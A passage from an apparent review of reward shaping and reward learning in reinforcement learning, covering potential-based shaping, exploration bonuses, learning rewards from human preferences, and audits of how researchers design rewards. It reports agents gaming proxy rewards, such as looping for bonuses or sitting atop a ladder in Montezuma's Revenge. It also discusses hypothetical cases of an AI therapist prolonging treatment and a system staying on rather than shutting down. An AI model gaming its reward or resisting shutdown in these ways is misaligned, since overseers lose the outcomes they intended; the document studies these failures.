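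Khabibullaev and Dandekar then raised all the non-terminal potentials by 1, which turned the reward for standing still into a penalty. Two of ten runs still failed, compared with none without shaping, so the reward for standing still cannot fully explain the failures, and the researchers leave the cause unresolved. They tested only two small tasks with a single PPO configuration, which also rescaled the rewards during training. The results show that a valid potential can make learning worse, but they are too narrow to show how often it does.

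### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee survives if the shaping reward is

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

where t is the moment when the agent arrived in s, and t + 1 the moment when it arrives in s′. The terms still cancel because the agent pays, on leaving a state, the same potential that it received on entering. If the designer raised the potential of state 2 from 1 to 3 while the agent stood there and then charged it the new figure, the agent would lose an extra 2 merely for having been there at the time. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the 2012 result to keep refining a potential throughout training.

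A potential can also depend on the action, but then the agent has to add the potentials back to its Q-values before it compares actions. Suppose stepping right in state 2 has a potential of 0.5 and stepping left has a potential of 0. Shaping lowers the optimal Q-value of stepping right from 1 to 0.5 and leaves that of stepping left at 0.81, so an agent that picks the action with the larger shaped value goes left.

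This correction caused an error that lasted several years. People often find it easier to say which actions are good than to give every state a number, so Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any such advice into a potential in 2015. While the agent learns the task, it also learns a potential Φ(s, a) from the advice. Once that potential has settled, it satisfies

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice(s, a)

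so the agent receives exactly the advice as its shaping reward. Harutyunyan and colleagues believed that the agent would have to correct only for the potential at the start of training. If that was zero, no correction seemed necessary.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), by Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues including Harutyunyan, identified the flaw. The sum telescopes to the potential at the moment counting starts, and by then the agent has learned a nonzero potential. Without the correction, advice worth 0.5 for each step to the right in the corridor would end up as the plain bonus of 0.5, and going back and forth would again be the best policy. Nobody had seen the method fail because the original experiments tested only good advice, such as "go right or down" in a grid with the goal at the bottom right.

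Behboudian and colleagues then added the missing correction. This restored the best policy, but good advice no longer sped up learning. Their alternative keeps the advice out of the reward. The agent learns ordinary Q-values from the true reward, and a separate bias pushes it towards the advised actions. The bias starts strong and fades to zero. In their experiments, this approach sped up learning when the advice was good and still led to the best policy when the advice was bad. It fits well with the view that shaping belongs to the solution method, since the advice is part of the algorithm and the reward function contains only the task.

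### Bonuses for exploring

Bonuses for novelty, like the one that helped the bird find worms, can also fail badly. An agent that earns reward whenever it cannot predict what it will see next may stay in front of a television that changes channels at random. Novelty depends on everything the agent has seen before, so an ordinary potential, which depends only on the present state, cannot express it.

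*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) therefore defines the potential on the agent's whole history of learning. In one example, only one of 100 levers gives a reward. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried, so it rises only when the agent pulls a new one.

In this setting, the bonus from the potential cannot always be cancelled at the end of an episode, because the agent keeps what it has learned. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Intrinsic Motivation*, convert exploration bonuses into potentials and cancel the accumulated bonus on the last step of each episode. Lidayan and colleagues object that this treats information as having no value after the episode ends. They prove a weaker guarantee that does not require the cancellation. If the potential never falls and has an upper limit, its growth eventually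 becomes negligible. From then on, the best policy under the shaped reward is arbitrarily close to the best policy under the true reward.

The count of levers meets both conditions, since it can only rise and stops at 100. With this count as the potential, the agent tried more levers than an unshaped agent and still settled on the one that gave reward. The experimenters also tried a plain bonus for varied behaviour. The agent with this bonus kept leaving the rewarding lever to pull others, because variety itself earned reward.

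Mountain Car, a standard test problem, shows how much the choice of potential matters. A car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up to the goal and has to gain speed by first backing up the opposite slope. Each time step costs 1, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues compared three ways of using the car's distance from the valley floor, with ten runs of PPO for each:

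| Use of the distance | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain bonus for the present distance | The car avoids the goal and collects bonuses |
| Present distance as an ordinary potential | The best policy is unchanged, but learning is no faster |
| Greatest distance so far, smoothed, as a potential on the history | The car learns to reach the goal sooner |

They suspect that the ordinary potential failed to help because the car has to roll back down to gain speed, and each time it does, it loses the bonus it gained on the way up. The greatest distance reached so far does not fall when the car rolls back. The first two rows show that making the bonus potential-based removed the bad incentive but did not make distance from the valley floor a good hint.

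### A humanoid learning to run

Most tests of potentials use grids or simple machines. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tested them on a simulated humanoid robot with ten controlled joints, which learned to run and turn on command. The baseline reward was for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, with penalties for jerky movement, large joint forces and falling. They added three shaping terms, for an upright body, a body height of 0.60 metres and symmetrical legs. One version added these terms directly to the reward at every step, and the other used them as potentials.

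They ran each version ten times and judged all of them by the baseline reward. The potential-based version learned slightly faster, a gain they call marginal, and ended with a slightly higher reward. Its results were also more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.946 at the end of training, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline alone.

The larger difference appeared when the weight of each shaping term varied from a tenth of its chosen value to ten times that value. The potential-based version changed little. With direct shaping, a heavy weight made the robot satisfy the shaping term but run worse, especially when the term rewarded an upright body, because a running body naturally leans and sways. There was a smaller effect of the same kind on the robot's height, which averaged 0.596 metres under direct shaping, close to the value in the shaping term,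 and 0.639 metres under the potential-based version. The direct term had in effect become part of the robot's objective, as the specification view predicts, while the same term used as a potential affected the result much less.

The comparison does not quite test the theorem, because Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping term. They used Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which made training more stable. This equals the exact formula plus a plain reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′), or 1% of the next state's potential at their discount factor of 0.99. In the corridor, where the discount factor is 0.9, the difference is large enough to matter:

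| Potentials of states 0, 1, 2 | Formula | Straight walk | Back and forth for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 0, 1, 2 | Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 1.09 | 1.47 |
| 0, 1, 2 | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0.81 | 0 |

Doubling the potentials is harmless under the exact formula, but under the shortened formula it makes the endless loop better than the straight walk. The humanoid still ran well at ten times the chosen weights, so the shortened formula did no visible harm there, but this result is for one robot and does not follow from the theorem.

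The baseline reward also did not fully specify what the experimenters wanted. Robots trained on it alone ran with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns, and both kinds of shaping corrected this. Robots trained with potential-based shaping also earned more baseline reward, so the inward-turned gait was probably a suboptimal one that the learner had got stuck in. If that gait had been optimal under the baseline reward, exact potential-based shaping would have kept it optimal.

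The guarantee is less useful when the base reward is flawed. *medR* (2026), on learning medical treatment from patient records, observes that invariance presupposes a base reward that already defines ideal behaviour, and some designers deliberately give up invariance when their base reward does not. In the boat race, a potential that rose along the course might have helped the agent find the finish, but the best policy under the game's score would still have been to circle in the lagoon.

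## What happens when a means is rewarded as an end

The bonus of 0.5 that kept the corridor agent from finishing was half the size of the reward for reaching the goal. A smaller mistake in the reward can do at least as much harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an environment where a slight mistake of one particular kind makes the worst possible policy optimal.

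It is a mistake to reward a state as if it were good in itself when it is valuable only because good things usually follow from it. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her choice alone does not show whether vegetables are an end for her or a means. If she likes the taste, they are an end, and her AI assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes the taste and eats them for her health, they are only a means, and the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

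### Mixing reward with value

Marklund and colleagues consider tasks that never end, and they rank policies by average reward per step. Let r* be the highest average any policy can reach. The optimal value V*(s) of a state s is the total amount by which the best policy's expected reward at each step exceeds r*, starting from s. A state close to a large reward has a high value even if its own reward is low.

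A proxy reward r̂ conflates reward and value if, after multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant, one gets

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

for some β above 0 and no greater than 1. Neither adjustment affects how the proxy ranks policies. Marklund and colleagues call β the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the proxy rewards value alone.

A designer could safely use V* as a potential, because the agent would then receive only the change in value from one state to the next. When a means is rewarded as an end, the agent instead receives part of a state's value again at every step it spends there.

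### A world with three states

Their example has a common state that is slow to leave, a means that costs 1 and an end that pays M:

| State | True reward | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to move to the means, which works with probability ε at each step |
| Means | −1 | Stay, or move to the end |
| End | M | Return to the common state |

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. The right policy is to keep moving on. A full round then takes 102 steps on average, with 100 in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. The agent earns 99 per round, or about 0.97 per step.

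Now suppose the designer gives the means a proxy reward of M/20, which is 5, and leaves the other two rewards alone.

| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep moving on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the means | −1 | 5 |

The end still gives 20 times as much reward as the means, but the agent can collect the 100 only about once in 102 steps, while it can collect the 5 at every step. A learner that maximises the proxy therefore stays at the means. Its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible, and it would do better by never leaving the common state.

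A reward smaller than 5 can cause the same failure. Staying at the means becomes the best policy under the proxy once the reward there exceeds 100/101, or about 0.99. The true reward there is −1, so an error of 2 is enough to cause the failure, even though the reward at the end is 100.

A little conflation produces an error of that size because the means has almost as high a value as the end. Counting from the common state, the end has a value of about 99 and the means a value of about 97, since the means is only one step from the end. Mixing in 2% of the value therefore raises the reward of the means by about 2. The proxy with a reward of 5 at the means corresponds almost exactly to a degree of conflation of 0.06.

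### What makes an environment sensitive

The main theorem generalises this calculation within the three-state world. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is optimal under a proxy with at least that degree of conflation has a true average of −1. The proof requires ε to be below a third of the minimum degree and M to be above 9 divided by the square of the minimum degree. These limits are stricter than necessary. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the proof covers only degrees of conflation above 0.3, but direct calculation shows that the result holds for any degree above about 0.0203.

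Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive in this way:

- Some states offer a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their own rewards are well below average.

The table shows how much the first property matters by holding M at 100 and changing only the time it takes to leave the common state.

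| Average wait in the common state | Degree of conflation that makes staying at the means optimal |
|---|---|
| 1 step | None |
| 10 steps | Above 0.12 |
| 100 steps | Above 0.020 |
| 1,000 steps | Above 0.011 |

If the agent can leave the common state in one step, it reaches the end every third step, and the right policy remains optimal even under a proxy that rewards value alone. The environment can therefore determine whether the same mistake in the reward is harmless or ruinous.

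The corridor resembles the sensitive kind. The agent can enter state 3 only once per episode, because the episode then ends, but it can return to state 2 any number of times. The bicycle that circled its starting point could likewise approach the goal again and again without limit.

Marklund and colleagues call a policy severely misaligned if no other policy does worse. This definition ranks policies but doesn't measure the loss, which depends on the penalty for being at the means. Here, staying at the means loses about 2 per step compared with the right policy. If there were no penalty, the agent would waste its time there but do no further damage.

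### Learned rewards can arrive already shaped

A careful designer could refuse to reward any means, as the textbooks advise. But developers often learn a reward function from people's choices, and it may then contain value that nobody added deliberately. In the usual procedure, people see pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and say which they prefer, and a program looks for a reward function that explains their choices. The standard method, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, assumes that a person prefers clip A to clip B with probability

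1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards within the two clips. What might happen after a clip ends plays no part.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, doubt that people choose this way. In their example, a person compares two clips of a robot looking for treasure on a grid, where each step carries a small penalty. One clip shows a single step to the left, away from the treasure, and the other shows two steps towards it. The first has the smaller total penalty, but most people would prefer the second because it makes progress. Someone who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, might prefer the first. The choice therefore depends on both what the person wants and what they believe will happen next.

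They therefore assume that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward within the clip plus the value of the state where it ends. If people do choose this way, but the learning algorithm models their choices as depending only on the reward within the clip, it will treat value as reward.

The corridor shows how. Give it a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, so that states 0 to 3 have values of −3, −2, −1 and 0. A person compares two clips that start in the same state, one with a step right and one with a step left. Both steps cost 1, so the standard method expects an even split, but a person who looks ahead chooses differently:

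| Both clips start in | How often the person prefers the step right | What the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| State 0 | 73% | State 1 pays 1 more than state 0 |
| State 1 | 88% | State 2 pays 2 more than state 0 |
| State 2 | 88% | State 3 pays 2 more than state 1 |

Rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four states, which are the states' values shifted by 3, fit these choices perfectly. Adding the same constant to all four rewards leaves the fit perfect.

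Marklund and colleagues prove this in general (Theorem 2). Suppose the learned reward depends only on the state, the data are unlimited, people compare single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons overlap enough to link all the states. The learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value. The proof also holds when the person's estimates of value are wrong, in which case the learned reward includes those errors.

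Theorem 2 leads to the worst policy in the three-state world almost regardless of the end's reward. With ε = 0.01, an agent trained on the learned reward stays at the means whenever M is above about 1.01. When M = 100, staying yields a learned reward of 97 per step, compared with 1.9 for moving on.

Marklund and Van Roy propose learning the reward and a person's value estimates as two separate functions. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how people's preferences fit together, the reward function expresses what the person wants even if their beliefs are wrong.

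### Atari agents that stop short

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes an early case. The researchers trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. A neural network learned a reward from up to 6,800 comparisons between clips lasting about 1.7 seconds, and the agents trained on that reward. In one test, the researchers trained a new agent from scratch using the reward network from a successful run, which they no longer updated. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent's learned reward rose while its game score collapsed.

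In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues describe a video, linked by Ibarz and colleagues, in which the agent climbs to the top rung and stays there. The learned reward is high as the agent climbs, which Marklund and colleagues take as a sign of conflation. The agent can complete the level only once but can stay on the top rung indefinitely.

The ladder does not show that human foresight caused the problem. In most of the experiments, a program chose between clips by comparing their actual game scores, without looking ahead. The frozen reward networks came from the best of several runs, and each experiment with human labels was run only once, so the agent on the ladder probably learned from the program's choices. Another explanation for such failures, offered by Ibarz and colleagues, is that the network did not learn exactly when a reward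 arrives within a clip. A network with this fault could reward the moments before a success even if nobody valued them.

The runs with human labels are better evidence that people reward means. The researchers told the contractors who labelled the clips to judge only the outcome visible in each one. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors valued hitting the ball above scoring points, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball and collecting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down deaths, which the game does not penalise, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

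In Beamrider, the human labels worked better than the program's, probably because the labellers' implicit shaping helped. The effect of this shaping therefore depended on the game. Random labelling mistakes also contributed to the poor results in Montezuma's Revenge.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation of the reward network only when they had stopped updating it. If labelling continues, people can mark down a new exploit once the agent starts using it. Continued labelling helps less when people approve of the behaviour that causes the problem, and the reward pits formed while people were still labelling.

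### A reward for good decisions

Foresight in people's choices does not have to produce a harmful reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, assume that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how much the agent's actions fell short of the best ones available. The learner then recovers the optimal advantage of each action:

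A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for every worse action. If an agent receives exactly this advantage as its reward, its total reward can never exceed 0, and it reaches 0 only by always choosing a best action, so the optimal policies stay the same. Potential-based shaping with the ideal potential produces the same reward.

In the three-state world with M = 100, the four possible rewards compare as follows:

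| Reward per step that the agent receives | Keep moving on | Stay at the means |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.97 | −1 |
| True reward, but with 5 at the means | 1.03 | 5 |
| Optimal value, counted from the common state | 1.92 | 97.06 |
| Optimal advantage | 0 | −1.97 |

Value and advantage both contain information about the future, but value rewards the agent for being in a good state, while advantage penalises it for choosing a worse action than the best one available.

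It therefore matters whether people compare clips by regret or by bootstrapped return. The two measures lead to the same choice if both clips start in the same state and chance plays no part, but they can lead to different choices when the starting states differ. Suppose that in one chess clip, a player with an overwhelming position carelessly loses a rook but is still winning, and in another, a losing player finds the best defence but is still losing. A person who judges by bootstrapped return prefers the first clip, and one who judges by regret prefers the second.

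Knox and colleagues cite their earlier finding that regret describes a set of human preferences better than the reward within the clip does. This counts against the standard assumption but does not show that people use regret rather than bootstrapped return. Marklund and Van Roy object that learning from regret works only if people's beliefs about the environment are correct. If someone prefers the step to the left because they wrongly believe that the treasure grid wraps around, a learner that assumes their beliefs are correct will infer a large reward on the left.

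An approximate advantage is also less safe than an exact one. In the corridor with a reward of −1 per step, stepping right has an advantage of 0, and stepping left from state 1 or 2 has an advantage of −2. Comparing clips of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to every reward, so the learned advantages could all be too high by 1.5. A step right would then give a reward of 1.5 and a step left would give −0.5. Each trip back and forth would add 1 to the total reward, so an agent without discounting would never finish.

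Knox and colleagues found this pattern in 90 small grid worlds. They compared an agent that maximised its total learned reward with one that took the highest-rated action in each state, a choice that doesn't change if a constant is added to every reward. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the difference was in the direction the researchers had predicted from the loop with the highest total reward. If that total was positive, the reward-maximising agent avoided ending the task, and if it was negative, the agent tried to end it. Including clips that continue past the end of an episode, where every reward is 0, brought the learned rewards closer to the right level but did not remove the error.

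Marklund and colleagues summarise these experiments by saying that an agent trained on an approximate advantage does poorly. Knox and colleagues conclude more mildly that the mistake is "not ruinous" on average. In a separate test, a Q-learner even learned faster from the approximate advantage than from the true reward. Knox and colleagues still warn that the learned reward often gives the agent an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the task. The regret formula, not people, generated all the preferences in these experiments, so the results show how a learner handles such preferences but not whether people have them.

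Knox and colleagues add that developers of several chatbots treated each reply as a separate choice and did not add up rewards over a conversation. Training an agent this way gives it no incentive to prolong a conversation to collect more reward, whether its learned reward represents advantage or something else.

### How far the example generalises

Marklund and colleagues state that their main theorem applies only to the three-state world, and they leave a more general theorem to future work. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They still expect people's anticipation of future rewards to strongly influence learned rewards.

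Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder to suggest how the problem could arise in practice. Therapists often treat the disorder by asking a patient to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer. Suppose the AI's reward comes from choices between transcripts of professional therapists' sessions, and these choices favour sessions in which the patient holds out briefly. A cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, so the AI could get more reward by repeating the short exercises forever. They concede that a responsible provider would notice and fix this, but expect the AI might then settle on some other means.

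They also imagine a designer who wants a system to shut itself down. If the designer rewards steps towards shutdown, the system may earn more by staying on and repeating them. Both cases are thought experiments, so they show how the two properties could occur outside a three-state world, but not how often they do.

Checking a learned reward against the true one can fail to catch conflation. In the three-state world, the proxy that assigns 5 to the means is wrong only in that state, by 6. An agent following the right policy is at the means for one step in 102, so the average error on that agent's data is about 0.06. Training on the proxy then moves the agent to the means, where the proxy is wrong. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves more generally that a sufficiently low test error guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed level of error there are realistic sets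 of data on which a learned reward can meet that level and still produce a bad policy.

Some later work also assumes that people look ahead. *SP3O* (2026) assumes that people watching a clip can predict what happens next, and learns from their choices without fitting a reward function. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people may prefer an unfinished sequence because they expect it to turn out well, even if it has earned no reward so far. Both propose new ways of learning from preferences rather than measuring how much harm conflation does. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of the three-state result in a large environment. Such a test could vary how long an agent needs to return to its goal and check whether agents trained on people's choices get stuck more often as that time grows.

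## Whether designers keep the two apart, and methods that help

Designers who write a reward function by hand can see every term in it, so keeping means and ends apart should be easier for them than it is when a program learns the reward from people's choices. Knox and colleagues checked whether researchers who train self-driving cars keep the two apart, and found that they mostly did not.

### An audit of driving papers

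The audit covered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Knox and colleagues included every such paper they could find in the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from venues that focus on driving. For ten of the papers, they tried to reconstruct the whole reward function. They usually had to write to the researchers, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

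Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers clearly used shaping and another two arguably did. One reward function, for instance, penalised changing lanes, although a driver may need to change lanes to get away from an erratic car. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers they studied closely. None of the eight separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether shaping left the best policy unchanged, and only two acknowledged using shaping at all. One of these two, by Jaritz and colleagues, also reported that their cars did not take the best line around the track, partly because the reward encouraged them to stay in the centre.

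Only three of the eight papers reported the return of their trained cars. The other five used different measures of performance, so when a car crashed often, readers could not tell whether it had failed to maximise its reward or had maximised a bad one.

Knox and colleagues then compared the returns for a car that stays parked and a car that crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten papers, and seven of those nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. This can easily happen when a designer rewards progress. If a full trip adds 1 and a crash subtracts 0.3, a car that crashes halfway gets 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, while a parked car gets 0.

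The other two reward functions passed this test but failed a harder one, which measures how often a car can crash before leaving it parked earns more reward than driving it. Suppose a completed 10-kilometre trip earns 1, a crash halfway earns 0.5 minus a penalty c, and parking earns 0. Driving and parking then earn the same when the car completes c − 0.5 trips for every crash. Including the half trip that ends in the crash, the car covers 10c kilometres per crash. With a penalty of 10, the break-even rate is therefore one crash every 100 kilometres. A designer who would accept only one crash in 500,000 kilometres needs a penalty of 50,000.

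A car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would still be acceptable under the strictest of the nine reward functions. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. The comparison concerns the crash rate the reward functions allow, not how often the trained cars crashed.

Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues suggest this may be why they saw no blatant loopholes in the published work, since a designer would notice a car driving in circles and change the reward. A designer is less likely to notice a car that drives slightly worse than it could.

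The audit describes the field only as of 2021, and only for driving. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 24 reinforcement learning experts about their most recent reward function, and 92% had designed it by trial and error. Booth and colleagues also point out that even Sutton and Barto depart from their own advice by adding an exploration bonus to the reward for one of the agents in their textbook.

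### Rewards that suit one learner

Booth and colleagues tested whether designing a reward function by trial and error fits it to one particular learner. They used a version of the grid world in which Singh and colleagues' agent had to drink before it could eat. An episode lasted 200 steps, and the true score was the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry. Each reward function assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and each number was one of nine values between −1 and 1. Booth and colleagues discarded the functions that obviously rewarded staying at the water, which left 5,196.

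They then trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward function for 2,000 episodes, and repeated this with different settings of the algorithm. For each setting, they ranked the reward functions by the true score the agents accumulated during training. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings.

| Settings compared | Kendall's tau |
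|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

A tau of 0.07 means that two reward functions picked at random rank in the same order under both settings only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

One reward function gave the agent 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Booth and colleagues tested it in 1,000 more runs at each of two discount factors. They estimated the average score, out of a possible 400,000, at between 86,653 and 101,922 with a discount factor of 0.8 and between 4,965 and 20,234 with a factor of 0.99.

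Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues trained four algorithms on 107 reward functions, and the highest tau for any pair was 0.25, between PPO and A2C, which both adjust a policy directly. For both, the best of the 107 functions was the true score with no shaping. Another function averaged 232,055 with DDQN but only 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the gap was smaller but still large, with the DDQN average between 94,790 and 182,944 and the A2C average no higher than 59,114.

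These experiments probably overstate how much a good reward depends on the learner. Each ranking is based on ten runs per reward function, and chance differences between runs would lower tau even if the settings stayed the same. The score also counts every step of training, so a reward function that leads to the right behaviour slowly scores low. And all the results come from one small grid world. The experiments still show that a reward function can work well for one learner and fail for another, as Knox and colleagues had suspected.

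### Thirty experts design a reward

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning work on the same task. The participants came from four American research universities, and 17 were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and explained their thinking aloud as they worked. They each received $40, plus another $10 if their agent ranked in the top ten by true score. The first 12 worked with a 6 × 6 grid but struggled, so the other 18 had a 4 × 4 grid.

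Every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone, so nobody needed to shape the reward, but 97% of the participants did. They tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and only two kept to one.

Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward function and checked whether it scored as well as the best policy under the true score. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. The other 16 participants, or 53%, had written a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout. Two of their reward functions show how this happened:

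| | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Fed but thirsty | Fed, not thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Participant 25 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |
| Participant 23 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Under participant 25's reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. The agent collects 0.3 on most steps there, but if it walks to the food, it may become thirsty on the way and receive −1 for many steps. Participant 23's reward works when the food is near the water, but when the food is far away, the best policy is to stay hungry and avoid thirst. Both participants rewarded the agent for not being thirsty, which matters here only because it lets the agent eat.

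The recordings suggest why people make this mistake. In 83% of the sessions, the participant ranked the four conditions from worst to best and gave each a number to match. Such a ranking doesn't account for how often the agent can collect each reward. Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them, Participant 23, warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, yet still submitted one.

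However, participants had been asked to train the best agent they could, and a reward function with the wrong best policy can still train a learner well if the learner never finds that policy. The 53% therefore measures how often the specification was faulty, not how often agents performed badly.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) fitted their reward to their chosen algorithm or settings. The count includes anyone who had tried and rejected a reward function that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. "Clearly better" meant 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or four more per 200-step episode. That threshold is low, and participants had no reason to make their reward work with algorithms they were not using. Some of the differences were much larger, though. With DDQN, participant 20's final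 reward function scored 1,031, while one they had rejected scored 138,092.

### Goals and rewards written by non-experts

People might specify tasks better if they stated a goal and left a program to write the reward. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) compared the two ways of specifying a task. Most of their participants had never taken a course in AI. Fifteen participants watched videos of blocks being stacked, a robot carrying a suitcase and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. After each video, they tried to specify the behaviour once as a goal and once as a reward. For the goal, they picked the facts that should be true at the end. For the reward, they filled in a table of scores for taking particular actions while particular facts were true.

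Rani and colleagues had expected goals to be easier to get right, but people wrote correct rewards more often. The most common mistake in the goals was to include a fact that was true only partway through. For example, someone might list "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot puts the suitcase down at the end, which makes the goal impossible to achieve. Two follow-up studies removed the difference:

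| Version of the study | Participants | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos that highlight facts becoming false | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Suitcase task only, with scores for facts but not actions | 15 | 67% | 67% |

The scoring in the main study slightly favoured rewards. A reward that allowed several best behaviours counted as correct if one of them matched the video, while an incomplete goal counted as wrong. Without those rewards, the figure of 47% falls to 38%. Participants still preferred goals, which took them an average of 82 seconds, compared with 149 seconds for rewards.

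Confusing means with ends ruined many of the goals but did less harm to the rewards, partly because of how Rani and colleagues set up the tasks. Their agents could not get stuck in loops, so the robot could not learn to pick up the suitcase again and again to collect the score for holding it. The study thus did not test the kind of failure that makes shaping dangerous in the corridor. It does show that people without training can write a usable reward for a simple task, and that they tend to describe the steps when asked for the result.

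### A fixed reference criterion

Booth and colleagues advise designers to define the reward twice, once as part of the problem and once as a setting of the learner. Bahrpeyma uses a broader idea, the reference criterion, which is the standard people use to judge the trained agent. In ordinary shaping, the criterion is the task reward R. When a method replaces R with a learned or generated reward, the criterion can instead be human judgement or an evaluator that plays no part in training. The idea also fits the view that the whole reward is a training tool, because the criterion does not have to be a reward function.

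Bahrpeyma sorts methods by what they do to R:

| What the method does | Example |
|---|---|
| Adds a changing term to R | A bonus for novelty that fades as places become familiar |
| Replaces R | A reward model that developers retrain on new human choices |
| Redistributes or relabels R | Scoring a failed attempt as if its outcome had been the goal |
| Leaves R alone and guides the learner in another way | A bias towards actions that an adviser recommends |

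The theorems about potential-based shaping apply directly only to methods that add a term of the right form to R. A designer using an arbitrary bonus needs another way to ensure that the bonus doesn't override the reference criterion.

### Fading the bonus out

The simplest way is to remove the bonus gradually. The learner receives R + wF, and the designer lowers the weight w from 1 to 0 during training. In the four-cell corridor, where F is the bonus of 0.5 for each step to the right, the best action in state 2 changes partway through:

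| Weight w | Bonus | Q-value of going right in state 2 | Q-value of going left | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.37 | Left |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.42 | Left |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.24 | Right |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 | Right |

Going back and forth stops being the best policy when w falls below about 0.54. The agent may not change its behaviour immediately, because it has learned high estimates for turning back and needs more training to correct them. A designer who ends training as soon as w reaches 0 could still get an agent that never reaches the goal.

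Knox and colleagues propose raising the collision penalty gradually to its true level, which works the same way because the shaping term that softens the penalty shrinks to zero. They did not test this. Behboudian and colleagues tested a related method with good results, but it fades out a bias towards advised actions instead of a reward.

### Letting the task score choose the weight

A designer who does not know how strong a bonus F should be can search for its weight w at two levels. The inner level trains an agent on R + wF, and the outer level measures the trained agent's return under the true reward R alone. The designer, or a program, then changes w and repeats the process, keeping the weight that gives the highest return under R.

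The table shows what the outer level would see in the corridor for agents that plan one or three steps ahead:

| Weight on the bonus of 0.5 | True return, planning one step ahead | True return, planning three steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0 |

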